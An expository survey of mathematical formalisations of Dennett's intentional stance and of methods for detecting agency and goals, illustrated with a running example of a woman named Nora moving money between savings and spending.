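Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* that the intentional stance can't explain how a system starts to act. When Nora opens her banking app, her muscles move her finger, motor neurons activate the muscles, and other neurons activate the motor neurons. One can follow this chain back indefinitely without finding the point where Nora began to act. Ohmura et al. distinguish four levels of agency, from lowest to highest: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating new goals, and determining one's own actions. They say that most work using the intentional stance starts from the lowest level, while philosophers who discuss free will usually assume the highest.

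In their own model, states such as beliefs and desires follow laws that the physical parts alone don't determine. A change in one of these states sets a new target, and feedback control then moves the body towards it, so the action starts with the change of target. This is a proposal about how a system could initiate its own actions, but a mathematical model can't show that people's brains work this way.

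Dennett had already granted much of the criticism when he wrote that intentional theory presupposes intelligence, which scientists still have to explain. The remaining dispute is whether beliefs and desires can be causes. List says that an intention causes an action if it makes the difference to whether the action happens. If Nora hadn't intended to move the money, she wouldn't have opened the app, and with the same intention in slightly different circumstances, she still would have. Her exact brain state is too specific to play this role, because many slightly different brain states would have had the same result. Ohmura and colleagues reject this kind of test for mental causes. In their view, it can't separate the effects of Nora's intention from those of her neurons, because nobody can change the intention without also changing the neurons.

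We don't have to settle this to predict Nora, but it matters if we want to change what she does. Dennett recommended switching stances to suit the task, using the intentional stance to play against a chess computer, the design stance to redesign it, and the physical stance to repair it. Switching also lets us compare other models with the usual model of an agent, in which a fixed procedure turns observations into actions and a clear boundary separates the agent from its environment. Without that comparison, people may come to believe that humans really have such a procedure and boundary.

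### Where the stance works

Dennett says that the intentional strategy works on people almost all the time and on most other mammals most of the time. He also applies it to birds, fish, insects and even clams, which stay shut until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed. He supports this with everyday examples that are hard to deny, but he doesn't count successes and failures or compare the results with another method's. He argues for what would follow if the strategy worked on a given system, but his argument can't be used to determine which systems it works on. Researchers have since built mathematical versions of the stance, partly to find out.

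Predictions based on beliefs and desires should be compared with those of a simple rule, because a simple rule can be hard to beat. If Nora has spent her savings in eleven of the last twelve months, we can predict that she will do it again without mentioning anything she believes or wants. An account of her beliefs and desires becomes more useful when something changes, such as when her car fails its inspection or her bank starts to charge for withdrawals. To test whether it predicts her behavior better than the simple rule, someone has to write down both predictions before the change and then see what she does.

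## What behaviour alone cannot settle

A year of Nora's bank statements is a small sample of her policy, which also covers what she would do after any other history, such as one in which her bank paid 20% interest or phones were free. An observer who knew her whole policy could predict her choices as well as anyone could, but couldn't tell from it alone what she wants, what she believes, or whether she is an agent at all.

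### A goal for every policy

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) presents a mathematical model inspired by Dennett's intentional stance. The paper is about as-if agents, systems whose behaviour fits a theory of rational choice, whatever is inside them.

They describe a system by its policy. At each step, the system receives one of finitely many inputs and takes one of finitely many actions, possibly at random. The observer knows how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs.

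The observer then invents an environment for the system to act in. The environment receives the system's actions and sends back inputs, and at each step it also produces a signal of success or no success, which the system never sees. It represents the system's beliefs about how the world works, and its goal, which is to bring about at least one success. The environment doesn't have to resemble the world the system is really in.

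The observer may attribute an environment to the system if the system's policy is optimal in that environment, meaning that no other policy has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. For example, if Nora always saved money, we could attribute to her an environment in which her car may break down and success means being able to repair it.

McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is the single best response to some environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. Such policies are therefore not unique to agents. A rock has one, as does a deterministic Nora who moves her money back every month.

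The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) constructs the environment from the policy. Suppose we write down what Nora would do after every possible history. We then imagine a world in which she has a 75% chance of success each day, as long as she has always acted as we wrote down. The first time she does anything else, she loses all chance of future success.

If Nora follows her actual policy, her chance of having had no success after ten days is 0.25¹⁰, or less than one in a million, and it keeps falling towards zero. If she departs from the policy on the first day, she has a 1 in 4 chance of never succeeding, because she gets only that day's draw. If she first departs from it on the third day, that chance is 1 in 64. The environment's inputs are also random, so every history has some chance of arising. Any policy that differs from Nora's after even one possible history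 therefore has some chance of never succeeding, while hers has none.

A policy that involves chance can't be uniquely optimal. If Nora tosses a coin to decide whether to save, her chance of success is the average of her chances if she definitely saves and if she definitely spends, and at least one of those must be as good as the average. We can still attribute an environment to her, but only one in which other policies would do equally well, such as one where nothing she does makes any difference.

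McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It is a precise version of the worry that Shah illustrates with a twitching robot, which maximises some utility function over histories. Showing that a system's behaviour is optimal for some goal isn't enough to identify the system as an agent. We also need some reason to prefer certain goals and beliefs to others.

The result loosely resembles a representation theorem such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which starts from an agent's preferences and derives utilities that are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. But McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour, which gives the observer less information, and have to attribute beliefs and goals together. The environments that fit a single policy can have very little in common, so the ambiguity goes well beyond assigning different numbers to the same ranking.

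### Beliefs that depend on the goal

Suppose Nora wants her mother to receive at least one birthday greeting today. Her mother's phone receives only messages when it is on wifi and only calls when it isn't. Nora thinks there is a 90% chance it is on wifi all day, so she sends a message, but gets no confirmation. She has time for one more attempt.

Nora should call, even though a second message is nine times as likely to get through. If the phone is on the wifi, her mother already has the greeting, so the second attempt matters only if the phone is off the wifi, and then only a call will work. This example is adapted from one by McGregor and colleagues, in which an optimal agent also ignores an environment with a probability of 0.9.

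They use it to explain how an observer can update the beliefs attributed to a system. After each step, the observer applies Bayes' rule to what the system did and sensed, and also assumes that the system hasn't succeeded yet, even if it has. They call this value-laden filtering, and prove that if a policy was optimal for the original environment, the rest of the policy is optimal for the updated one. After Nora's message, the updated environment is one in which the phone is certainly off the wifi. If we had updated only on what she did and sensed, we would still have put the chance of wifi at 90%. In an environment with that chance, where a second greeting counts as a success, she should have sent another message.

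We can also get the same call by changing the attributed environment so that success can happen only once, and then applying Bayes' rule in the ordinary way. In this version, Nora still thinks the phone is probably on the wifi, but knows that if it is, a second message would achieve nothing. So we can't tell from her call whether she is certain that the phone is off the wifi or thinks it's probably on. The second description is clearly more natural, but nothing in the model favours it.

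### Agents with limited memory

The updating result holds for agents with unlimited memory, and for any class of limited agents that allows what McGregor and colleagues call splicing. A class allows splicing if, whenever it contains two policies, it also contains the policy that follows the first until a particular history occurs and then switches to the second. An agent with a poor memory may be unable to make this switch, because it has to remember that the history has occurred.

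The simplest example is a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem that Piccione and Rubinstein devised in the 1990s. A driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look the same and he can't remember whether he has passed any. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he drives on forever. His best policy is to decide at random. If he turns off with probability *p* at each exit, his chance of leaving at the second is (1 − *p*) × *p*, which reaches its maximum of one quarter when *p* is one half.

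So among drivers with no memory, a random policy is uniquely optimal. The earlier argument about coin tosses doesn't apply, because a driver who tosses one coin at the start and sticks to the result has to remember it.

Updating also fails here. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the best policy for the rest of the journey is to turn off immediately. He still turns off only half the time, so his policy isn't optimal for the updated problem, even though it was optimal for the original one.

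Randomness isn't the cause of this failure. Suppose a machine with three memory states has to press a start button and then keep copying whichever of three lights came on last. It needs one state for the start button, so it can't copy all three lights perfectly. After the start, a machine that copied all three lights and pressed the button only very rarely would do better. McGregor and colleagues use a task like this to show that the best machine for the whole task may not be the best for the part that remains.

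This limits how far the result applies to existing agents, since people and animals have limited memory. We may be able to describe a forgetful person as making the best use of a poor memory, but we can't always also describe their beliefs as following value-laden filtering.

McGregor and colleagues also say that their model lacks a crucial part of Dennett's view, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that it believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. They suspect that a better account of limited agents would help to rank attributions, but they have only begun one. The model also can't distinguish believing that there are seven biscuits in a jar from believing that the square of their number is 49, because it represents only the situation that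 a belief is about. A person might act on one of these beliefs and be slow to work out the other, so the model can't account for many ordinary delays and mistakes.

### Checking the internal states

One response is to require more than the right behaviour. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) consider machines whose internal state determines their output. They assume that we know how a machine's internal states change, and test whether those states could represent beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must act without seeing the full state of the world.

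An observer assigns a belief to each internal state of a machine, consisting of probabilities for the hidden states of some imagined world. The assignment has to pass two checks. When the machine receives an input and moves to a new state, the new state's belief must be exactly what Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input. The machine's output in each state must also be the best action given that state's belief and the goal the observer attributes to the machine.

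Their worked example is a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1. The observer reads it as the probability that a hidden variable has the value 1 rather than 2. Below 0.1188 the machine outputs action 1, and otherwise it outputs action 2. Suppose its state is 0.5. In the imagined world, action 2 makes it 45% likely that the variable will be 1 at the next step. It also makes the input "1" 90% likely if the variable is then 1, and 40% likely if it is 2. If the machine receives that input, Bayes' rule gives:

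(0.45 × 0.9) ÷ (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The machine's own rule for changing state also gives 0.648. If the input is "2" instead, both calculations give 0.12, so the machine outputs action 2 again. After another "2", both give about 0.105, and the machine changes to action 1.

The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct. The machine could still pass if it were connected to a world that works quite differently from the imagined one, though its actions might then be poor choices. It also never observes how well it is doing.

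This test is stricter than asking whether a policy is optimal for something. For example, a device that has only one possible input and shows heads or tails at random fails the test. Bayes' rule gives a single new belief after each step, so the two states the device might move to must have the same belief. They would then need the same best action, but one shows heads and the other tails. McGregor and colleagues would still allow us to attribute a goal to the device, as long as any behaviour would serve that goal equally well.

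But every deterministic machine can still pass trivially. We can imagine a hidden world that is an exact copy of the machine and goes through the same states in response to the same inputs. On this interpretation, the machine always knows which state the world is in, and its goal is to give whatever output it in fact gives in that state. The machine then passes both checks, so knowing its internal states rules out some interpretations but doesn't show which of the remaining ones is right.

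The test also excludes systems that we might want to include. Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating, so someone who updates only approximately would fail. They say they chose these assumptions for precision, not because they consider them realistic for living organisms. Nobody could apply the test to Nora, since it requires a complete account of how her brain's states change.

### The same choice, opposite wants

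In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume the observer knows how the environment works and ask only what a person wants. They explain a person's policy with two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents the person's goals by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns those goals into actions and contains all of the person's rationality and biases.

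Suppose Nora has to make one choice, between a phone and savings, and she takes the phone. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of phone | Value of savings | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora is rational and wants the phone | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the highest value |
| Nora is anti-rational and wants the savings | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lowest value |
| Nora follows a fixed rule and wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Take the phone, whatever the values |

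More observations don't remove the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows Nora's whole policy. For every situation, the first explanation gives a value of 1 to whatever she would do there and 0 to everything else. The second gives −1 to whatever she would do, and the third gives 0 to everything. All three still fit. Every reward function fits every policy, because we can always pair it with a planner that produces that policy regardless of the reward function.

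When many theories fit their data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help us choose "Nora wants to save but is impulsive in shops" over the strange explanations in the table. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the sensible explanation of Nora is the shortest program that generates her whole policy. We can use that program to compute her policy, then add a few instructions that describe her as valuing exactly what the policy does and always taking the option with the highest value. We could instead describe her as wanting nothing and following the policy as a fixed rule. Both of these strange explanations generate the same policy and are only slightly longer than the sensible one, however short it is.

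We can also reverse the sign of every goal in the sensible explanation and have the planner reverse it back. Under this explanation, Nora wants to be poor but is bad at pursuing that goal, and the program is again only slightly longer. Dennett's test for real patterns, which is whether a description is shorter than a full list of the data, has the same limit. It may show that Nora's spending has a pattern, but all these explanations describe that pattern.

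The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because a language could be designed to express the sensible explanation in a single character and make every rival enormously long. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition here, but most ordinary languages can express operations like "reverse the sign" in a few instructions.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the strange ones. To state it fully, we would have to specify the size of each bias in each situation. In experiments, for example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the digits of their social security numbers, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. These are good reasons to think the sensible explanation is complicated, but the conjecture isn't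 proved, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't define "sensible" precisely enough to prove it. The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on this conjecture.

### Learning what people value

This problem matters to researchers who hope that machines can infer human values from behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a machine manages Nora's 500 dollars, and its only evidence about her values is that she usually buys phones. It should buy her a phone if she is rational, but lock the money away if she is anti-rational.

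Caution helps only a little. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues, for a closely related problem, that whatever a machine does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if the machine tosses a coin to choose between saving and buying, its expected loss is half the largest possible loss, whichever option Nora wants.

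One reply is to assume that people are roughly rational. In a common version, a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If Nora buys the phone on 80% of Saturdays, the phone's value to her must exceed that of the savings by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. This works well if her mistakes are occasional, but if she makes the same mistake most weeks, the machine will count it as strong evidence of what she wants.

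It might be better to assume that Nora has a known bias. Owain Evans and colleagues have inferred people's preferences together with biases such as giving too much weight to the present. If we assume that Nora counts anything in the future at half its value, as in the model that gives her a different self for each day, one set of values explains both her saving on payday and her buying a phone on Saturday.

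But we have assumed that the bias affects her on Saturday. Someone else might say that Nora truly values enjoying herself now and is irrationally cautious on payday. Both accounts predict the same transfers. We might prefer the first account because it fits what we think we know about people, but that supposed knowledge already includes judgements about which of their choices are mistakes.

Asking Nora what she wants doesn't solve this problem, because her answers are also part of her policy. A planner that makes her act against her wishes could also make her misreport them. In practice we have good reasons to take her answers seriously, but those reasons include the assumption that people usually try to say what they want. People's reports of their values also change with things as trivial as question order.

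Armstrong and Mindermann call these added assumptions normative, and hope that a few simple ones would be enough to infer the rest from data. They point out that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so people must already share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. I think they draw the right conclusion from their theorem. The theorem gives us no reason to take seriously the idea that Nora wants to be poor, but it does show that our confidence that she doesn't comes partly from what we assume about human beings. A machine would have to be given those assumptions to share that confidence.

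### What experiments on the environment can recover

Researchers can also change a person's situation and see what they do. If the person always chooses optimally, this can resolve much of the ordinary ambiguity about their goals. Such experiments don't help by themselves when the planner is unknown, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what Nora would do in every situation. But they can be very informative when combined with an assumption about what the agent wants. Levine (2026) explains how in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, using an example about two medical treatments.

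Suppose treatment 1 works only on patients with a certain gene, and treatment 2 works only on patients without it. An experimenter controls the share of patients who have the gene and tells the doctor this share, but not which patients have it. The doctor wants to cure as many as possible, and we know she thinks that treatment 2 cures 60% of patients without the gene. As the share rises, she switches from treatment 2 to treatment 1 at 40%. The two treatments must look equally good to her at that point, so if *x* is the cure rate she expects from treatment 1 among patients with the gene:

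0.4 × *x* = 0.6 × 0.6, so *x* = 0.9

We have learned one of her beliefs without asking her. Richens and Everitt proved a general version of this result. If an agent responds well to each of a large family of changes to its environment, and we know its utility function, we can recover an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that affects its utility. Their theorem covers decisions that don't alter those parts of the environment, and assumes that the agent knows which change the experimenter has made. Neither this theorem nor the later one about agents that handle many multi-step goals shows that the agent has a separate model inside it.

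The calculation works only if we know the doctor's goal. Suppose she values a cure by treatment 1 twice as much because it has fewer side effects. Her switch at 40% then implies that 2 × 0.4 × *x* = 0.36, so she expects a cure rate of only 45%. The same behaviour fits a doctor who thinks treatment 1 is very effective and one who thinks it is less effective but values its fewer side effects. As Levine says, we can't infer both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour without further assumptions.

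Levine also describes a tradition in neuroscience that represents a goal as a probability distribution over what the agent would like to observe. A creature that puts nearly all of its probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Treating utility as the logarithm of this probability translates between this approach and the usual theory, so the mathematical form of a goal doesn't sharply separate it from a belief. However, agents in this tradition also value information for its own sake, which can lead them to act differently from agents in the usual theory.

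Experiments can still rule out many descriptions of what a system wants and understands. If we connect a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool a room that is already cold. This rules out the claim that it both wants a warm room and understands how to get one, though we could still say that it now wants the room to be cold.

### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

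Before we ask what a system wants, we have to decide what counts as the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one of four choices an observer has to make before calling anything an agent. They argue that each choice affects one of four conditions of agency, which they adapt mainly from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. They call the set of choices a reference frame.

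| Condition of agency | What the observer has to choose | Why the choice matters |
|---|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | Where the boundary is | A stick may count as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which variables to include in a causal model | One set of variables may reveal an agent where another doesn't |
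| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat stuck at 20°C fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°C" |
| It adapts its behaviour | Which changes count as adaptation | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes |

Describing Nora involves such choices. If she sets up an automatic transfer to her savings account, we can count the transfer as part of how she saves or as something her bank does. If she buys a phone after seeing an advertisement, a causal model that leaves out the advertisement may make her look more like the source of the purchase.

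The argument about goals is the strongest of the four. It rests on proven results about inverse reinforcement learning, including that a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. The argument about boundaries is weaker, and Abel and colleagues concede that some readers may see that condition as different in kind from the others. When we move the boundary, we may be asking about a different system.

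They say that their argument is purely philosophical and that they haven't yet defined reference frames mathematically. The argument does show that an observer has to make these choices. To show that the answer is arbitrary in a case like Nora's, they would also need two sensible frames that give different answers about whether she is an agent. Such frames are easier to find for a thermostat than for a person.

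Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system, so agency could not be an objective feature of anything.

The objection needs further argument, because a property can depend on a reference frame and still be objective. A train's speed is zero relative to a passenger and 100 km/h relative to someone on the platform, and both figures are objective facts about its motion. Physicists also have a rule for converting one figure into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency, so for now the comparison with physics shows what their view would need.

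Kagan and colleagues want to look at mechanisms instead of behaviour, because behaviour can mislead us about what produces it. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and two systems may act alike for different reasons. Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes. Systems in the first react to inputs without memory, those in the second have a memory but process information by fixed rules, and those in the third change their own rules in response to what has happened. They propose that only systems in the third class can be agents, though not all of them need be.

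This gives researchers something to measure, but the classification still depends on how the observer describes the system. Suppose a system adjusts a number that controls how strongly it reacts to heat. If we treat that number as part of its rules, the system changes its own rules and belongs to the third class. If we treat it as part of its memory, the system follows one fixed rule for updating its memory and belongs to the second. Kagan and colleagues' examples show a similar difficulty. They put on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats in the second, although engineers commonly use both names for the same kind of device.

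Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. One option they mention, from Dennett, is to choose the frame that is most useful for predicting or explaining the system. A frame's usefulness would still depend on what the observer wants to predict, but once the observer has decided that, they can check how well each frame predicts it.

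## Comparing agent and mechanism descriptions by their predictions

An observer can find a goal to fit any deterministic policy, so the question is whether a description with a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than one without. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give a way to calculate the answer.

A device description states directly how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, whereas an agent description states a goal and leaves the observer to work out which outputs would serve it. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola. If we said instead that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain the parabola. The network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also just reacts to its input, but its device description is a huge list of numbers, while the agent description "it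 wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because its device description, "start heating below 20°C", is about as simple as its agent description, "keep the room close to 20°C".

### Agents against devices

The observer doesn't know in advance which device or which goal to consider, so Orseau and colleagues use a mixture of each kind. A mixture is a weighted average of the predictions of everything on a list, and Bayes' rule moves weight towards the entries that have predicted well so far. If the observer starts with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

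A ÷ (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent mixture gave to everything the system did, and D is the probability that the device mixture gave to it.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device on their list chooses its next move based on what is in the square ahead (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colours) and which way it last moved. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. The mixture also covers devices that respond at random. In effect, it learns the probability of each move separately for each situation. The first time a situation arises, it gives every move a 25% chance. If the situation has arisen three times and the triangle made the same move each time, the mixture gives that move a chance of four in seven.

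An agent on their list wants to reach one of the balloons. At each step it makes a best move towards that balloon, except that it errs with some fixed probability. The observer doesn't know the error rate, so the mixture covers every rate from 0 to 100%. If all three of the triangle's moves so far have been the best ones for some balloon, an agent description with that goal gives a four in five chance that its next move will be too. This mixture adapts faster than the device mixture because moves observed in one place inform its predictions everywhere.

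Orseau and colleagues score each mixture by its negative log likelihood, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the whole path. Lower scores are better, and a gap of 2.3 means that the better mixture assigned the path about ten times the probability.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
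| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 900 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The third path shows that a system can make many mistakes and still count as an agent. The balloon was hard to reach, so even a clumsy route to it is unlikely to come from simple reactions.

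The last path shows a weakness of the method. Giving every move a 25% chance would score 138.6 on it, better than either mixture. Orseau and colleagues assume that one of the two mixtures produced the path, so the odds of 12 to 1 show only that the device description predicts the path better than the alternative, not that it predicts it well.

### When the goal changes

In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. The device mixture scores 64.5. The mixture of agents with a single fixed goal scores 92.1, because much of the path is a mistake whichever balloon is the goal. If these were the only two options, the odds would be about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device.

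Orseau and colleagues then added agents that can change their goal. The probability of a change at step *t* is 1 ÷ (*t* + 1), so it falls from 10% at step 9 to 1% at step 99. The score drops to 30.3, and the odds that the triangle is an agent are now about 700 trillion to one. Including a change of goal at step 20 adds about 4.4 points to the score, because both the time of the change and the new goal were unlikely beforehand, but treating half the path as a series of errors would add much more.

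The winning description has the form of the switching cluster from the 2019 forum post. It is a good example of a cluster predicting behaviour better than either a single agent or a mechanism, but it isn't evidence that the triangle has parts. A single agent that wanted to approach one balloon and then reach the green one would take the same path, and so would an agent that learned something on the way that made the first balloon less attractive. Neither was on the list of descriptions being compared. The experimenters in these tests could also steer the triangle along any path, so a high score for the agent description shows how well it fits the path but doesn't show what is inside the triangle.

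### How the lists affect the verdict

Suppose we apply the same calculation to 24 of Nora's choices over a year, in which she saves on all 12 paydays and spends on 12 later Saturdays. A device mixture that takes the day into account learns one habit for paydays and another for Saturdays, and scores 5.1. An agent mixture with two possible goals, saving and spending, scores 18.0, because Nora acts against each goal half the time. Predicting each choice with even odds would score 16.6. By this test, the odds are about 400,000 to 1 that Nora is a device rather than an agent.

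The goal-switching agents from the grid wouldn't help, because they rarely switch and Nora switches at every choice. But if we add a third goal, to save on paydays and spend on Saturdays, the agent mixture scores 4.3, slightly better than the device mixture. One could object that this goal only restates the device's rule, and it does make the same predictions about these 24 choices. The two descriptions would differ only if the goal also implied something about choices we haven't recorded, such as what Nora would do if her payday fell on a Saturday.

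Orseau and colleagues also consider much longer lists, which include every device or goal that a computer program could specify and give shorter programs more weight. This removes the arbitrary choice of four balloons. But a device's program can itself contain a goal and a method of planning, so describing an agent as a device adds only the length of the planning method. Over a long record, this extra length may make little difference to the comparison. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. Since the time agents spend planning isn't penalised, almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising agents too, for example by counting the length of each goal twice.

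We cannot calculate how large that penalty should be. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. The test is still useful when the lists are reasonable and the gap is large. Few people would dispute that running in circles is better described as a reaction than as a poor attempt to reach a balloon. The test is much less useful for Nora, because adding one goal reversed the result.

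### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a given goal predicts a system, without listing devices. An observer applies their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, in four steps:

1. Choose a utility function that the system might be pursuing.
2. For each level of average utility that a system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This gives one model of behaviour for every level of competence, and assumes nothing else about the system.
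3. Pick the model that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the score of someone who guesses at random.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese on its left or its right. It can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best model in the set also gives an 80% chance to the move towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is

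0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess gives each move a 50% chance, so its figure is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between its figure and this one, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its figure is 0 and its goal-directedness is 0.69. A mouse that moves at random has a goal-directedness of 0.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling every utility or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the score. This matters because the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. Simpler approaches don't have this property. If we predicted the perfect mouse's behaviour by making the probability of each move proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility, the average logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's moves would be −0.13. Doubling the utilities would improve it to −0.018,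 even though the mouse would behave the same way and want the same things.

A system also scores 0 for any utility it can't affect. The highest possible score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the number of options at each decision, so a mouse that makes ten perfect choices between two options scores 6.9. We therefore can't directly compare the scores of systems that face problems of different sizes.

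A system that minimises a utility function scores as high as one that maximises it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because the measure shows how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always getting it. They note that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. That convention would be sensible, but it would be a decision about how to read the score, not something learned from the mouse. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has the same trouble deciding whether Nora wants to be rich or is trying and failing to be poor.

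If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score for any utility function over some chosen variables, such as the location of the cheese. If those variables include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always say that the system wants to do what it does. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative.

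Nora's score depends on which variables the utility can use. Suppose the utility depends only on whether her 500 dollars are in savings after each choice. She puts the money there on payday and takes it out on Saturday, so whatever level of competence we assume, we can't predict her choices better than by flipping a coin, and she scores 0. If the utility can also depend on the day, she scores 1.39, the maximum for two choices with two options each. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as the evidence provided by a particular set of variables. A low score may just mean that we didn't think of the right variable.

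They also prove a result about intermediate goals. Suppose Nora's choices affect her ability to repair her car next month only through her bank balance at the end of this month. Then she is at least as goal-directed towards the balance as towards the repair. If this assumption holds, we can find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting a month, but we can't tell from the score whether she values the money for itself.

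MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the system towards the cliff. In one test, they enlarged the goal from one square to four, which made it easier to reach. An optimal policy's score, measured against its own goal, fell from 37.8 to 18.9 because many other policies would now also do well. But its score for the best utility function they could find stayed between 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than its actual goal did.

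Another test varied the error rate. When the policy erred 10% of the time, it scored only 2.4 for the reward it was built to pursue, but 26.1 for the best utility function found. One likely reason is that the measure's models make fewer errors when errors lose more utility, whereas these policies erred as often at the edge of the cliff as elsewhere. In both tests, the utility function that best predicted the policy was usually not the one it was pursuing. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to learn what Nora wants by finding the goal that best predicts her.

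The measure also compares predictions based on the goal only with random guessing. A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese by simple reflex scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that plans. In *Agents and Devices*, the reflex would be a rival description of the mouse's behaviour and might be chosen over the goal.

### Changing the effects of an action

Another approach is to change what a system's actions do and see whether its behaviour changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

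In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 25% chance of slipping and ending up on the opposite side. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and going left gets it with probability 30%, so the mouse goes right. An experimenter can make the cheese usually appear on the left, or change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. After enough trials to notice either change, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left.

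Kenton and colleagues use such experiments to identify what the mouse wants as well as whether it is an agent. Suppose the mouse responds to changes in the ice. It might care about which square it stands in, or only about the cheese. To find out which, the experimenter can make the mouse equally likely to get cheese in every square. If the mouse stops responding to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

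Under certain assumptions, a series of these experiments provably identifies every decision, what each decision is for, and which decisions belong to the same agent. One assumption is that every agent responds optimally to every change, so the proof covers only ideal agents, even though the test is meant for finding agents in the world. An existing agent might adapt to some changes and not others. Suppose Nora's bank starts to charge for withdrawals and she keeps moving her money back every Saturday. She may be following a habit, or the charge may be too small to matter to her, and the experimenter would have to raise the charge to find out which.

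The test excludes thermostats, which don't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But a thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the finished policy doesn't adapt but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

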